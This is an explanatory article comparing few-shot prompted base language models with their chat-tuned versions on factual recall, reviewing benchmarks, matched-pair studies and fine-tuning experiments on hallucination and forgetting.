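# Few-shot prompted base models compared with chat-tuned models on factual accuracy

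## Base models, chat-tuned models and few-shot prompting

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next in a text. A *base model* has been trained only to continue text. A *chat-tuned model*, the kind used in products such as ChatGPT, is a base model trained further to follow instructions and converse. When researchers give both versions of a model the same factual questions, with no search engine or documents, the base model often does better if a few solved examples come before each question. Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024) reported such a gap in the LLaMA, Falcon and MPT model families in *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*. Researchers disagree about how general the gap is and what causes it.

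### From base model to chat-tuned model

Developers make a base model by *pretraining*. They run a very large body of text through the network, have it predict each token from the ones before, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens of filtered web pages, books and English Wikipedia. The model learns facts as a by-product, even though no sentences are marked as facts to remember, because the word after "the capital of Peru is" is easier to predict if the weights hold the answer. Newer recipes add more steps. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models whose main pretraining run is followed by a "midtraining" stage and a stage that extends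 the length of text the model can handle. The result is still a base model.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that continuing a web page is a different task from helping a user. Their method for turning GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT became the template for chat tuning. It starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). Forty contractors wrote example responses to users' requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.

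The next stage is *preference tuning*. The contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that the reward model gave its responses higher scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead, which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. The order of the stages also varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows OLMo 2 7B from its base version through SFT, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, while Apertus 1.5 8B had reinforcement learning before DPO.

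A base model and the chat-tuned model made from it form a *matched pair*. Both start from the same stored knowledge because tuning begins with the base model's weights and then alters them. Tuning also uses far less text than pretraining. InstructGPT was tuned with 13,000 demonstration prompts, while GPT-3 was pretrained on 300 billion tokens.

Measurements inside the networks support the same conclusion. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, gave a model a true statement about a city and its country, then a false one that differed only in the city. They copied the network's internal activations from the true run into the false run, one position at a time, and recorded which copies shifted the model's output from "false" towards "true". The results map where the network stores the relevant knowledge. Across seven sets of statements, the maps for Llama 3.1 8B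 and its tuned versions correlated at 0.98 or higher. Copying activations from the base model into the tuned model also nearly always worked, but the reverse often failed, which suggests that tuning adds new representations to the old ones. These were very simple statements, though, and the model only had to classify them as true or false. A tuned model can store a fact in the same place as the base model and still fail to produce it when asked.

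Identifying the base model from which a chat-tuned model was trained takes some care. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, traced the ancestry of seven model lines and found that InternLM2's SFT version descends from InternLM2-Base. The similarly named InternLM2-7B had received additional pretraining, so using it as the baseline would mistakenly attribute the effects of that pretraining to tuning.

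### One question put three ways

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can name the founder of the German band Tangerine Dream. The table shows three ways to ask, with examples adapted from the prompts of Yuan and colleagues. The continuations are invented to illustrate typical behaviour.

| Way of asking | Text that the model receives | Plausible continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question to a base model | Who founded Tangerine Dream? | Which of their albums sold best? What was their first film score? Test your knowledge with our quiz. |
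| Three solved examples, then the question, to a base model | Question: Which company built the AMC Gremlin? Answer: American Motors Corporation. Question: In what year did the Whistler House Museum of Art open? Answer: 1908. Question: Who is Ellen S. Baker's mother? Answer: Claire Shulman. Question: Who founded Tangerine Dream? Answer: | Edgar Froese. |
| Chat interface to a chat-tuned model | The bare question, between hidden markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins | Edgar Froese founded Tangerine Dream in West Berlin in 1967. |

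The first continuation is normal behavior for a base model, which reproduces patterns found in web text. On the web, a question often appears in a list of other questions or at the start of an article that answers it only later. The solved examples in the second row make a short answer of the right type far more probable than other kinds of continuation. Placing solved examples before the question is called *few-shot prompting*, and giving none is called *zero-shot* prompting. Both prompts to the base model are *completion prompts*, meaning plain unfinished text with no chat formatting.

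Brown and colleagues illustrated why base models need examples with LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. The passage alone doesn't indicate that the continuation should be exactly one word, so a base model also assigns probability to longer endings. A few completed fill-in-the-blank examples make the one-word format clear. Yuan and colleagues noticed a similar problem with factual questions, which base models tended to answer at length even when instructed to be concise. A single solved example more than doubled LLaMA-7B's score on a strict test, although the share of its outputs that contained the right answer hardly changed.

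Few-shot examples do not change the model's weights, and they affect its probabilities only while they are in the prompt. Brown and colleagues included the unchanged weights in their definition of few-shot prompting to distinguish it from fine-tuning. They typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as GPT-3 could take in at once. The examples in a factual test normally concern other subjects and do not give away the answer, so a correct reply has to come from information already in the model or from a lucky guess. A tester can also give solved examples to a chat-tuned model, as Yuan and colleagues did when they used the same prompts for every model.

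### Tests of answering from memory

In *closed-book question answering*, the model answers from its weights alone, with no documents or search. TriviaQA, a standard short-answer test, is a large collection of trivia questions with lists of accepted answers. Testers usually score it by *exact match*, which counts an answer only if it equals an accepted one after normalisation. The procedure in *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) is typical. The researchers put 32 solved examples before each question and kept the model's output up to the first line break, comma or full stop. They then converted it to lower case and removed articles, punctuation and surplus spaces before comparing it with the reference. They had to cut the output because a base model often goes on to write another question after its answer.

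SimpleQA Verified is a newer short-answer test of 1,000 factual questions that Google researchers selected from an earlier OpenAI set and corrected. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

To test factual accuracy in long answers, researchers often ask models for biographies and score them with *FActScore*. The method splits a biography into individual claims and calculates the share that a reference source, usually Wikipedia, supports. A short, cautious biography can therefore score higher than a long one with more correct facts. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested models on biographies of 183 people and reported the average numbers of correct and false claims alongside the score.

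*Abstention* means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. Exact match gives it no more credit than a wrong answer, whereas SimpleQA Verified records it separately. Abstention also complicates comparisons within a matched pair, because developers can train the chat-tuned model to decline, while a few-shot prompt in which every example has an answer, like the one in the table, gives the base model a pattern of always answering.

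*Temperature* is a setting that flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities before a program draws the next token. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable next token.

### What the few-shot base model is a baseline for

A base model's score when prompted with solved examples estimates how much the model could state correctly before tuning. If the base model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and its chat-tuned version answers 52, the eight-question gap could be due to tuning or to the way the models were tested. Without the base model's score, it would be unclear whether the chat-tuned model had failed on facts it could state before tuning or on facts it never learned in pretraining.

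If the base model were given no examples, tuning would get credit for knowledge when much of the improvement came from replying in the expected form. Ouyang and colleagues therefore compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 alone and with GPT-3 given a few-shot prompt that made it better at following instructions. Lin and colleagues also used a few-shot base model as the reference for long answers, giving the base version of Llama 2 70B five example biographies in its prompt.

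The estimate reflects only what one prompt brings out, and another prompt may bring out more. Brown and colleagues found that additional examples usually helped GPT-3 but sometimes did not, so where possible they tried several numbers of examples and kept the best. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the fact, as *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (2026) notes about such tests in general. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish several things that a single score combines: whether the weights store a fact, whether the model can pick it out from a list of options, whether it can produce it unaided, and whether it words the answer in a form that the scorer accepts. A fact counts towards a few-shot closed-book score only if the model meets the last two conditions. Apart from lucky guesses,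 then, the baseline is a lower limit on the model's knowledge. The same caution applies to the chat-tuned model, whose score also depends on the prompt.

The other limit is practical, because outsiders need access to the base model to run the comparison, which in practice means public weights. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not publish base weights for their leading models. For some years, outsiders could pay to query two small closed base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, which were not trained to follow instructions, according to OpenAI's *davinci-002* page. But OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it had no plans to release new models through the completion interface that these models used. Its *Deprecations* page later listed 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for both. OpenAI defines shutdown as the point when a model stops accepting requests through the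 standard interface.

Open developers may publish the weights of a base model without those of the end-user model, or the reverse, so the European Open Source AI Index tracks the two separately. OLMo, Apertus and Qwen3 8B are among the models with both, and the first two also have public checkpoints from the stages in between, so researchers can see at which stage a score changes. The evidence on matched pairs therefore comes from open models, many of them with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Only the developers of the strongest closed systems can test directly whether this evidence carries over to those systems.

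### Four views of the gap

One view is that tuning lowers recall, and Yuan and colleagues attribute the weaker scores of tuned models to instruction training itself. A second view, which Lin and colleagues support with their biographies, is that tuning trains models to make claims beyond what they have learned, because the example responses contain facts that are new to the base model and long, detailed answers earn higher rewards. A third is that the facts survive tuning and only the way of answering changes. Chen and colleagues recovered most of the seemingly lost answers in one sample with a four-example prompt, though they had tuned their models on medical exam questions rather than for chat. A fourth view is that chat-tuned models are as accurate as their base models or more truthful. Its supporters can cite InstructGPT's gains on a truthfulness test and the mixed results in *The Hallucinations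 Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024), where factuality scores rose after tuning in some matched pairs and fell in others.

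## The case that chat tuning lowers factual recall

The simplest explanation for the gap is that tuning makes the model recall fewer facts than before. If so, a chat-tuned model should give fewer correct short answers than its base model when both receive the same prompt, and the loss should appear in models from different developers. Most of the matched pairs that researchers have tested fit both predictions, but the loss ranges from nothing to about half of the base model's correct answers.

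### Eleven matched pairs on FACT-BENCH

Yuan and colleagues provided the broadest early evidence with a test called FACT-BENCH. They started from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triplets of a subject, a property and an object, such as "Jacob Viner, doctoral advisor, F. W. Taussig". They kept only triplets whose object appeared in the subject's Wikipedia article, because they could reasonably assume that every developer had pretrained on Wikipedia. They also chose properties that nearly always have a single right answer. A language model then turned the triplets into 20,000 questions across 20 domains. Half come from the most popular quarter of each domain, judged by page views, and half from the least popular quarter.

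To compare models, they drew a sample of 2,000 questions, checked each by hand and replaced the 201 that were ambiguous or had no support in Wikipedia. They put these questions to 31 models from 10 families, with the same ten solved examples in every prompt. The table gives exact-match scores, in per cent, for the eleven matched pairs among these models. The last column repeats the comparison under a looser rule, which accepts any output that contains the right answer.

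| Base model and tuned version | Base | Tuned | Gap | Gap under the looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, Vicuna-7B | 35.1 | 31.0 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| LLaMA-13B, Vicuna-13B | 41.2 | 38.4 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| LLaMA-33B, Vicuna-33B | 48.9 | 44.0 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Falcon-7B, Falcon-7B-instruct | 30.5 | 22.5 | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| Falcon-40B, Falcon-40B-instruct | 42.3 | 40.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Falcon-180B, Falcon-180B-chat | 53.5 | 49.3 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
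| MPT-7B, MPT-7B-instruct | 30.5 | 27.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| MPT-30B, MPT-30B-instruct | 36.1 | 31.5 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Mistral-7B, Mistral-7B-instruct | 40.8 | 27.2 | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| BLOOM-7.1B, BLOOMZ-7.1B | 18.2 | 15.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| UL2, FLAN-UL2 | 23.5 | 23.9 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

The base model scored higher in ten of the eleven pairs. With 2,000 questions, chance can move a single score by a point or two, so the narrowest gaps would mean little on their own. Ten results in the same direction are much harder to attribute to chance, even though several pairs share a model family. Vicuna-33B's score was a tenth lower than LLaMA-33B's, and the tuned Mistral-7B's score was a third lower than its base model's.

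The exception is UL2, a Google model whose tuned version, FLAN-UL2, answered eight more questions correctly. Google tuned it on a large collection of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions, rather than on conversations. This difference alone does not explain the result, because BLOOMZ was tuned similarly and still scored three points lower than BLOOM.

Part of the gap comes from wording, because exact match marks a full sentence wrong even when it contains the right answer. Under the looser rule, which does not penalize the tuned models for extra words, the average gap in the other ten pairs shrinks from 5.0 points to 3.9, but none of the ten gaps disappears.

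The gap between base and chat-tuned models does not clearly shrink with size either. For Falcon, it is 8.0 points at 7 billion weights, 2.3 at 40 billion and 4.2 at 180 billion. For LLaMA, it is widest in the largest of the three pairs.

Yuan and colleagues hypothesized that the drop is an "alignment tax", a loss of abilities that occurs when developers train a model to follow instructions and human preferences. Their experiment does not rule out that some tuned models scored lower because the prompt was unlike anything in their tuning data. They used the same prompt for 31 models, so it could not match the chat format that each developer used in tuning.

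In medical tests from the same period, Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2023) also found, in *Med-HALT*, that instruction tuning and RLHF made models worse at avoiding false medical statements. The effect was stronger in Llama-based models than in Falcon or OpenAI's models. But the tests also measure abilities other than recall, such as judging a suggested answer that may be wrong and recognising nonsensical questions.

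### The instruction tax study

In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (October 2026), Khalil and Mourad addressed the problem of differing prompts by questioning tuned models both through the chat interface and with the same completion prompt as the base model. The paper describes their entry to the AKBC shared task, a competition to fill in a database of facts from a language model's memory. The rules allow open models with up to 32 billion weights and forbid search, outside sources and fine-tuning.

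Each item names a subject and a relation, and the model has to supply every correct answer. For Albert Einstein and "city of death", the answer is Princeton. For Barack Obama, who is alive, the correct answer is an empty list. The test set has 475 items covering six relations: the area of a place, the seating capacity of a venue, the winners of an award, the neighbours of a country, the stock exchanges that list a company, and the city where a person died.

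A number counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference value. For lists, the score combines completeness and precision. If the model's list S and the reference list G share T entries, the item scores 2T / (|S| + |G|), where |S| and |G| are the lengths of the lists. A model that names four neighbours of a country with five, and gets three right, scores 6/9, or about 0.67. If the reference list is empty, an empty response scores 1 and any guess scores 0. Nearly a fifth of the items have no answer, so always guessing loses a lot of points.

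Khalil and Mourad first ran a quick test to decide which model to enter in the competition. They took 100 items about areas from the validation data, worded each request in several ways and sampled about ten answers at a time. They recorded how often the most frequent answer was right, and also the *sampling ceiling*, the share of questions for which at least one sample was right. No method of choosing between the samples can score above that ceiling. The table shows the results for the four matched pairs. Its last column comes from a later experiment on all six relations.

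| Model | Base, completion prompt | Tuned, chat | Tuned, completion prompt | Sampling ceiling, base then tuned | Loss on the full task when only the weights change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-27b | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.95, 0.69 | 0.085 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.84, 0.47 | 0.085 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90, 0.87 | 0.016 |
| gemma-2-27b | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82, 0.77 | 0.000 |

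The base version of Google's gemma-3-27b got 88 of the 100 areas right. The chat-tuned version got 59 through its chat interface and 58 with the base model's prompt. This largely answers the objection to FACT-BENCH, at least for this model, because the tuned version did hardly better in its own format. Across the four pairs, a tuned model's scores in the two formats never differed by more than 0.05.

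The sampling ceiling is the share of places for which a model produces the right area at least once across its samples. Its fall is more striking than the fall in accuracy. The base version of gemma-3-27b produced the right area at least once for 95 of the 100 places, compared with 69 for the tuned version. In the smaller gemma-3-12b, the ceiling dropped from 0.84 to 0.47. Khalil and Mourad concluded that the tuned models had forgotten facts, but about ten samples can miss an answer that a model still gives occasionally.

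The ceiling fell by only 0.05 in gemma-2-27b and 0.03 in Mistral-Nemo. These tuned models still produced nearly all of the right answers that their base models did, but their most frequent answer was wrong more often. Khalil and Mourad therefore distinguish a large loss, in which right answers disappear from the samples, from a small one, in which right answers still appear but in fewer samples.

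### From the quick test to the full task

For their entry, Khalil and Mourad used the base version of gemma-3-27b. They prompted it with statements rather than questions, giving completed examples such as "The total area of Lake Victoria is 68800 square kilometres" and then an unfinished statement about the new subject. About a third of the examples for list relations end in "none", which shows the model that an empty answer is possible. The system samples many continuations and keeps only the answers that recur often enough. The researchers fitted the threshold for each list relation on training data, and if no answer meets it, the list stays empty. The system also checks whether a person is alive before asking for a place of death, and it asks yes-or-no questions about doubtful award winners.

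This system scored 0.684 on the official test. The researchers' best system using the chat-tuned version of gemma-3-27b scored 0.568, and the organisers' baseline scored 0.296. The researchers had put serious effort into the chat-tuned system. Its prompts defined each relation, included six example items, and gave a different hint for each sample, such as going round a country's borders clockwise. The tuned model then checked each candidate answer separately, and a statistical model combined these signals to choose the list with the highest expected score.

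The base model's system did better on all six relations, but by very different amounts:

| Relation | Tuned model, chat | Base model, completion prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a place | 0.617 | 0.820 | 0.203 |
| Seating capacity of a venue | 0.160 | 0.316 | 0.156 |
| City of death | 0.480 | 0.570 | 0.090 |
| Stock exchanges that list a company | 0.784 | 0.872 | 0.088 |
| Winners of an award | 0.271 | 0.338 | 0.067 |
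| Neighbours of a country | 0.946 | 0.958 | 0.012 |

Numeric relations, which allow only a narrow range of right answers, show the largest losses. Country borders show almost none, partly because both systems scored close to perfect on them. Yuan and colleagues found that dates and numbers are harder for language models in general. Tuning may do the most harm to facts that the base model can only just produce, and less to common knowledge such as borders, which it recalls more reliably, but neither study tested this directly.

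The difference of 0.116 between the two systems overstates how much tuning hurts, because the systems also differ in their prompts and in how they choose answers. Khalil and Mourad therefore ran the complete system from their entry on both versions of all four pairs and submitted the results to the official scorer. They changed only the weights, keeping the prompts, the number of samples and the procedure for fitting thresholds the same.

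With the tuned weights, the score fell by 0.085 for both gemma-3-27b and gemma-3-12b, by 0.016 for Mistral-Nemo and by 0.000 for gemma-2-27b. For gemma-3-27b, nearly three-quarters of the original difference remains when only the weights change, and the rest comes from the interface and the method of choosing answers. On a test of 475 items, a loss of 0.085 is equivalent to about 40 items going from fully right to fully wrong, and a loss of 0.016 to about eight, which could easily be chance.

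The weights-only runs are the best evidence for the view that tuning lowers recall. They show a substantial loss in two models with the prompt and scoring rule unchanged, but they also show that a developer can tune a model without this loss. Khalil and Mourad write in their abstract that instruction tuning decreases factual recall, but these runs support only the narrower claim that it sometimes does.

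### Why the loss differs between tuning runs

Model size cannot explain the difference between gemma-2-27b and gemma-3-27b, since they are about equally large. The developer cannot fully explain it either, because Google made both. Khalil and Mourad attribute the difference to the particular tuning run. But they compared finished models and did not vary the tuning recipe, so they could not identify which part of the recipe lowers factual recall.

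The two Gemma generations also differ in pretraining. The base version of gemma-3-27b got 88 areas right against 72 for gemma-2-27b, so its score had more room to fall. That cannot fully explain its larger drop, because after tuning it scored lower than gemma-2-27b, at 0.59 against 0.64. Something in the newer tuning run erased the advantage of the newer pretraining, at least on this test.

The content of the tuning data is one likely factor. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on three sets of questions and answers: facts the model could already recall, facts it could not, and a mixture. The model tuned on the first set consistently performed best. Two developers can therefore follow the same tuning steps and get different results if one of them uses example answers full of facts the base model cannot recall.

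Another factor is whether the developer takes measures against forgetting. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes one such measure. During reinforcement learning, researchers kept training the model on hand-picked, high-quality samples alongside the new tasks, with the stated aim of preventing it from forgetting valuable data. This suggests that developers regard the loss as a real risk, whatever its usual size.

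Studies of other families show the same unevenness. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) compared six pairs on specialist knowledge, including economics, scoring by rank instead of exact match. Base models generally did better. Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 did worse in every domain after tuning, while Qwen2-1.5B and Llama3.1-8B declined less and occasionally improved. An earlier version of Mistral-7B also had the widest gap on FACT-BENCH, yet Mistral-Nemo, from the same company, lost hardly anything in tuning.

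A small average loss can also include much larger losses in some categories. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) counts the questions that a model answers correctly before tuning and wrongly afterwards. For four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the overall rate was between 6.7% and 8.5%. The rate for knowledge and question answering was 6.8% in the model with 3 billion weights, 15.0% at 7 billion, 23.4% at 14 billion and 15.3% at 32 billion. In the two largest models, this was the highest rate of the eight categories. The rates for science and technology stayed at or below 6.5%.

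These figures include only questions that go from right to wrong during tuning. Others go from wrong to right, so a rate of 23.4% does not mean that accuracy fell by 23.4 points. But with losses at that rate, the tuned model's answers are an unreliable guide to what its base model could answer, even when the two have similar scores.

### How far four pairs can carry the claim

Khalil and Mourad acknowledge that four pairs are too few to establish how widely the loss applies. Three of the four are Gemma models, and both large losses come from Gemma 3. Google probably used much the same tuning recipe for both sizes of Gemma 3, in which case the four pairs cover only three recipes, one that hurt recall and two that hardly did.

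The test of areas has only 100 items, so the margin of error for a single score is around ten percentage points. The fall from 0.88 to 0.59 is far outside that margin, but the differences of 0.08 in the other two families are within it. The researchers also reported each model's score with the wording that worked best on those same 100 items. They point out that this inflates the scores slightly, especially for models whose results vary a lot between wordings.

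More importantly, the test of areas exaggerates how much tuning lowers recall of other facts. It showed a loss of 0.08 for gemma-2-27b, while the full task showed none. For gemma-3-27b, the loss shrank from 0.30 with identical prompts to 0.085. Areas were convenient because a program can check a number. Khalil and Mourad recommend the test for ranking candidate models, which it did well, but its figures don't estimate how much a tuned model has lost overall.

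The full task may also favor base models, because the researchers developed its prompts and extra steps for the base version of gemma-3-27b. A system designed around tuned models might narrow the gap. However, the researchers refit the thresholds for the other models, and their separate chat system for gemma-3-27b scored lower than the tuned version did in the completion system.

FACT-BENCH compensates for some of these weaknesses. It covers many more model families and has 2,000 questions with several types of answer, but it doesn't test each model in its own chat format. The instruction tax study does so for only a few models. Together, the two studies make it hard to attribute the whole gap to prompts or chance. Neither covers larger recent matched pairs, since the largest pairs in the instruction tax study have 27 billion weights and the larger ones in FACT-BENCH date from 2023.

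### Developers' scores for larger models

A few developers of very large open models have published scores for both the base and chat-tuned versions on the same factual test. The test is either SimpleQA, which OpenAI wrote to be hard for language models, or its corrected version, SimpleQA Verified. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Thinking" is a mode in which a tuned model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

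| Model | Test | Base model (number of examples) | Tuned, no thinking | Tuned, high effort | Tuned, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | SimpleQA | 35.3 (5) | 31.0 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SimpleQA | 26.5 (5) | 27.7 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SimpleQA Verified | 30.1 (25) | 23.1 | 28.9 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SimpleQA Verified | 55.2 (25) | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |

Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Its score fell by 4.3 points after tuning, despite the measure against forgetting. *Kimi K2 Base*, Moonshot AI's download page for the model, reports both scores as the share of correct answers, but it states the number of solved examples in the prompt only for the base model. Moonshot also tested DeepSeek-V3, from another Chinese company, and the tuned version scored 1.2 points higher than the base version.

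*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports losses in two models, Flash (284 billion weights) and Pro (1.6 trillion). Without thinking, the tuned version of Flash scored 7.0 points below its base model, and the tuned version of Pro 10.2 points below. These gaps are bigger than FACT-BENCH found in most of its pairs, even though the models are far larger and newer, so scale had not removed the difference.

DeepSeek tested the two versions under different conditions, however. It gave the base models 25 solved examples and graded their answers by exact match, which can reject a correct answer for its wording. For the tuned models, it sampled responses at a temperature of 1.0 and reported the average success rate of a single response. Sampling at that temperature lowers the tuned models' scores because it sometimes selects a less probable answer, and any tendency to abstain lowers them further. Nobody has measured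 the net effect of these differences, so the gaps of 7.0 and 10.2 points don't show how much tuning removed.

All three of these models improved with tuning on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, even without thinking. Kimi K2 rose from 69.2 to 81.1, DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 68.3 to 83.0 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 73.5 to 82.9. Their scores fell on the test that requires them to recall obscure facts unaided, but rose on MMLU-Pro, which lists the options and rewards reasoning. A developer who mostly follows exam scores can therefore miss a loss confined to obscure facts.

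Gaps in reporting make a loss of recall easier to miss. The Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 reports give TriviaQA scores of 85.1 and 85.6 for the larger base models, but none for the tuned versions. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) explains that its evaluation after tuning concentrates on reasoning and agent work because pretraining largely determines scores on knowledge tests. Its main table of knowledge scores therefore covers only base models, and the new one scores 42.3% on SimpleQA Verified. If tuning often lowers scores by several points, as the DeepSeek-V4 figures suggest, a base score is likely to overstate the accuracy users will get from the tuned model in its fastest mode.

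At maximum thinking effort, the tuned Flash model beat its base model by 4.0 points, and the tuned Pro model beat its base model by 2.7. At high effort, the next setting down, Flash nearly matched its base model, but Pro recovered only 1.2 of the 10.2 points it had lost. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) also reports that reasoning models do better than their base versions when a question requires a systematic search through stored knowledge, and suggests that tuning may harm direct recall more than this kind of search.

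The comparison at maximum effort favors the tuned models, though. They could write up to 384,000 tokens before answering, while the base models just continued a list of questions and answers. Khalil and Mourad's figures indicate that base models could also gain from extra computation. The base version of gemma-3-27b produced the right area at least once for 95 places, but its most frequent answer was right for only 88. DeepSeek did not report scores for its base models with a comparable amount of computation.

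## The case that tuning teaches models to claim more than they know

A second explanation of the gap is that chat tuning trains a model to give confident, detailed answers whether or not its weights hold the facts, so the tuned model *hallucinates* (states false things as facts) more often. Researchers have tested this in small experiments that control which facts a model sees during tuning. They have also counted the true and false claims in longer answers, mostly biographies.

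### How imitation could teach a model to guess

Suppose a request in the SFT data asks for the birthplace of a minor composer, and a contractor looks it up and writes "Graz". If the base model already holds this fact, the easiest adjustment is to produce stored facts when asked. If it doesn't, training still raises the probability of "Graz". The model can memorise the new fact, which usually takes many repetitions, or it can learn a general rule, such as answering any question about a birthplace with a plausible city. It would then apply that rule to every composer whose birthplace it does not know.

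In both cases, training minimises −log p(y | x) for a request x and an example response y. This loss depends only on how probable the model makes the response, not on whether the model had any grounds for it. The contractor can't easily correct for this, because nobody can tell from a question alone whether the base model knows the answer. Writing "I don't know" for every difficult question would train the model to withhold some facts it knows.

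Leo Gao's 2021 Alignment Forum post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, argues that models tuned to imitate people can learn to claim more than they know, because those people may know more than the model does. The argument became widely known through a public lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023 by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead developer of ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, Schulman described the base model as holding a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on this graph and outputs tokens. If the tuning data contains facts missing from the graph, the model learns to output an answer anyway.

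In the same month, Goldberg (2023) asked in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* why reinforcement learning should work better than learning from demonstrations. One possible reason, based on Schulman's argument, is that reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, so a developer can penalise a wrong guess more heavily than an admission of ignorance.

### Tuning on known and unknown facts

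Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 and short closed-book questions. They put each question to the base model many times, with different solved examples in the prompt. They called a fact "HighlyKnown" if the model always answered correctly and "Unknown" if it never did, with two categories in between. They then tuned the model on sets of the same size with different shares of Unknown facts.

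The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others, and its accuracy on test questions fell roughly in proportion to the number of Unknown examples it learned. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from the tuning data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could cause errors about who founded a company. Stopping training before the model had learned the Unknown examples avoided much of this loss, as did replacing their answers with "I don't know".

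Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with open models. They tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. During the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question-and-answer format and reached 93% on the test. As it memorised the Unknown facts in later passes, its accuracy fell to 78%. A model tuned on HighlyKnown facts alone finished at 96%. The drop in accuracy in this experiment came from learning new facts, not from tuning as such.

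Half of the examples in this mixture were Unknown, and training continued until the model had memorised nearly all of them. Ordinary tuning data should do less harm. Kaplan and colleagues also tuned the model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses, and tested it on held-out factual questions. The base model scored 82.0% and the tuned model finished at 79.5%, a loss of 2.6 points before rounding.

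They then repeated the Alpaca run with *self-distillation*, which penalizes shifts in the model's output probabilities away from those of an earlier snapshot. This version finished at 85.2%, above the base model, and did slightly better than ordinary tuning on a test of instruction following. It seems that a developer can avoid much of the loss and still teach the model to follow instructions.

The LLaMA-7B tuning runs by Yuan and colleagues fit this result. On FACT-BENCH, the copy tuned on 2,500 known facts scored 33.0% by exact match, the copy tuned on 2,500 unknown facts scored 27.6%, and the copy tuned on a mix of the two scored 29.3%. The gap between known and unknown facts is about 109 of the 2,000 test questions. The answers in both sets were true, so the difference came from whether the base model already knew them.

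### Interference between similar names

Kaplan and colleagues propose that models lose facts they had learned well because new facts partly overwrite old ones when the network represents their subjects similarly. A habit of guessing does not obviously explain this loss.

To test this, they invented places and tuned the model to assign each to a real country. Some of the names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The number of invented places ranged from a thousand to a million, and the model learned all of them. With a million name-like places, accuracy on real locations dropped by 39 points. With random identifiers, it dropped by at most 4 points at any scale.

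The researchers also made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place with random characters. At 10,000 places per set, accuracy fell by 10.3 points for the fully name-like places, 7.2 with one piece replaced, 3.8 with two, and 2.1 for the random identifiers. Accuracy fell more for the sets whose internal representations in the base model were closer to those of real cities before tuning.

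They explain the pattern with a simple mathematical model of memory. Each subject has an internal vector k, and each possible answer has a vector u. Suppose the network takes one training step on a new fact with subject j and answer a. For an old subject h, the score of an answer y then changes by approximately

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

Here η is the size of the training step, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets are inner products, which are large when two vectors point in similar directions. The last factor compares the two subjects. Bergadena's vector resembles Milan's, so teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan. Training on a random identifier shifts the model just as strongly towards that identifier's answer, but the identifier's vector is less similar to Milan's, so the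 effect on Milan is smaller.

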